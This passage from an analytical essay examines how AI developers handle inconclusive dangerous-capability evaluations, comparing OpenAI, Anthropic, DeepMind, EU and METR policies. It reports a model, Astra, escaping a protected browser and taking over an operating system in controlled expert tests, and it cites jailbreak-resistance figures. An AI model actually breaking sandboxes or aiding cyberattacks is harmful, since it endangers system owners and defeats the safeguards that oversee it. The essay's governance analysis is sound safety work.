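On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because it might have seen that material during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during this test. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and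 took full control of an operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

If a threshold concerns whether a model can do something at all, demonstrations like these are strong evidence that it can. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems and the most detailed published examples concern one browser and one operating system.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that, despite the finding, OpenAI planned to release the model soon but limit its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. OpenAI said it had tested its safeguards and considered them sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI added filters and monitoring to catch requests that got through.

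OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the finding. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. The restart therefore depended on those safeguards, not on publishing a verdict about Astra first.

### What the written policies require

Anthropic's 2025 policy specified what to do when a model's capability could not be ruled in or out. But the version adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall risk assessment, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must discuss how that affects the previous report.

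An overall assessment can use evidence that does not fit a single test, which helps when the tests are as mixed as they were for Opus 4. But it makes it harder to say when a result is inconclusive, and so to attach a fixed consequence to one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues partly from the claim that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already assessed as very low. Such a comparison needs its own margin of error, as in a bioequivalence study.

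OpenAI describes the precaution as a decision about each model. For ChatGPT agent, it wrote that it had "chosen" a precautionary approach. An internal Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders review the test results and decide whether a model meets the threshold. The GPT-5.3-Codex assessment does not give a confidence level for ruling out High capability or a date by which OpenAI must settle the question.

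Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets early-warning thresholds below its critical capability levels. An alert is supposed to come before a model reaches the critical level, which gives the company time to prepare a response. This works like a zone entirely below the limit, since an alert calls for action but doesn't show that the model has reached the critical level. The protection this provides depends on how far the alert threshold is below the critical level and how much capabilities can rise between tests.

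The safety and security chapter of the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a general default for inconclusive results. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, so they cannot proceed while a risk is undetermined. They must include a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the possibility that tests understated what the model can do. But the chapter sets no numerical margin or error level, and a company can still find the risk acceptable because of its safeguards, without determining what the model can do.

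*AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted for developers to adapt. Under the template, a developer that cannot find "reasonably strong evidence" that a model lacks a dangerous capability must act as if the model has it. The developer must then put safeguards in place, or halt development and deployment until it can. A committee and an outside organisation decide which capabilities the evidence rules out. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting its evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must halt frontier development. This deadline doesn't apply to the decision about capabilities, and the template leaves many of the thresholds blank.

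### A sound default or a way to avoid an answer?

Supporters see these cases as responsible behaviour under uncertainty. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, cites OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent as a good example for other developers. If a company waits for definitive evidence, that evidence might come from an attack. Requiring the same safeguards for models with inconclusive results as for models that have crossed the threshold also removes the incentive to test too little.

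But a developer that can already release the model with safeguards has little reason to finish testing. Finding that the model is above the threshold would bring bad publicity, and finding that it is below may be of little use once the developer has built the safeguards. OpenAI's repeated wording for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 fits this explanation, though perhaps nobody knew how to settle the question safely. A direct test of whether novices can make a biological weapon is too dangerous to run, and every substitute leaves some doubt.

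The right safeguards may depend on how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold, and "cannot rule out" covers a wide range of probabilities. In the running example, with a uniform prior, an inconclusive count can mean anything from about a 5% to a 95% probability that the true rate is above the threshold. With the losses assumed earlier, restricted release was the best choice up to about 15%, and above that it was better to hold the model back. None of the announcements gives such a probability, so readers cannot tell whether restricted release was the right response.

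Readers also cannot easily check the safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent* argues that OpenAI's standard for protecting High models from theft is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that it has been met. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was also about what OpenAI was required to do after it had chosen the stricter category. If a developer interprets both the test results and the safeguard requirements, calling a model High may commit the developer to weaker safeguards than the label suggests.

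Astra is evidence that developers do not always prefer to leave the question open. OpenAI announced its doubt before release, delayed valuable work and then reached the less convenient conclusion in under a month. It probably helped that testers could demonstrate cyberattacks in a controlled setting, which is much harder for biological weapons. However, OpenAI itself decided which work could continue during the delay and when its safeguards were good enough.

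A precautionary default protects the public only if the developer admits that it cannot rule a capability out, so the developer's discretion matters most when it decides that a model has passed. Claude Sonnet 4 had two scores in the zone that called for more evaluation, and GPT-5.2-Codex may have missed a threshold by a few attempts. Their developers judged both models to be below the relevant level and applied the lighter safeguards. Those judgements may well have been correct, but a false pass would have looked the same. Such judgements would be easier to check if developers published in advance the upper bound that a model must stay under for a capability to be ruled out.
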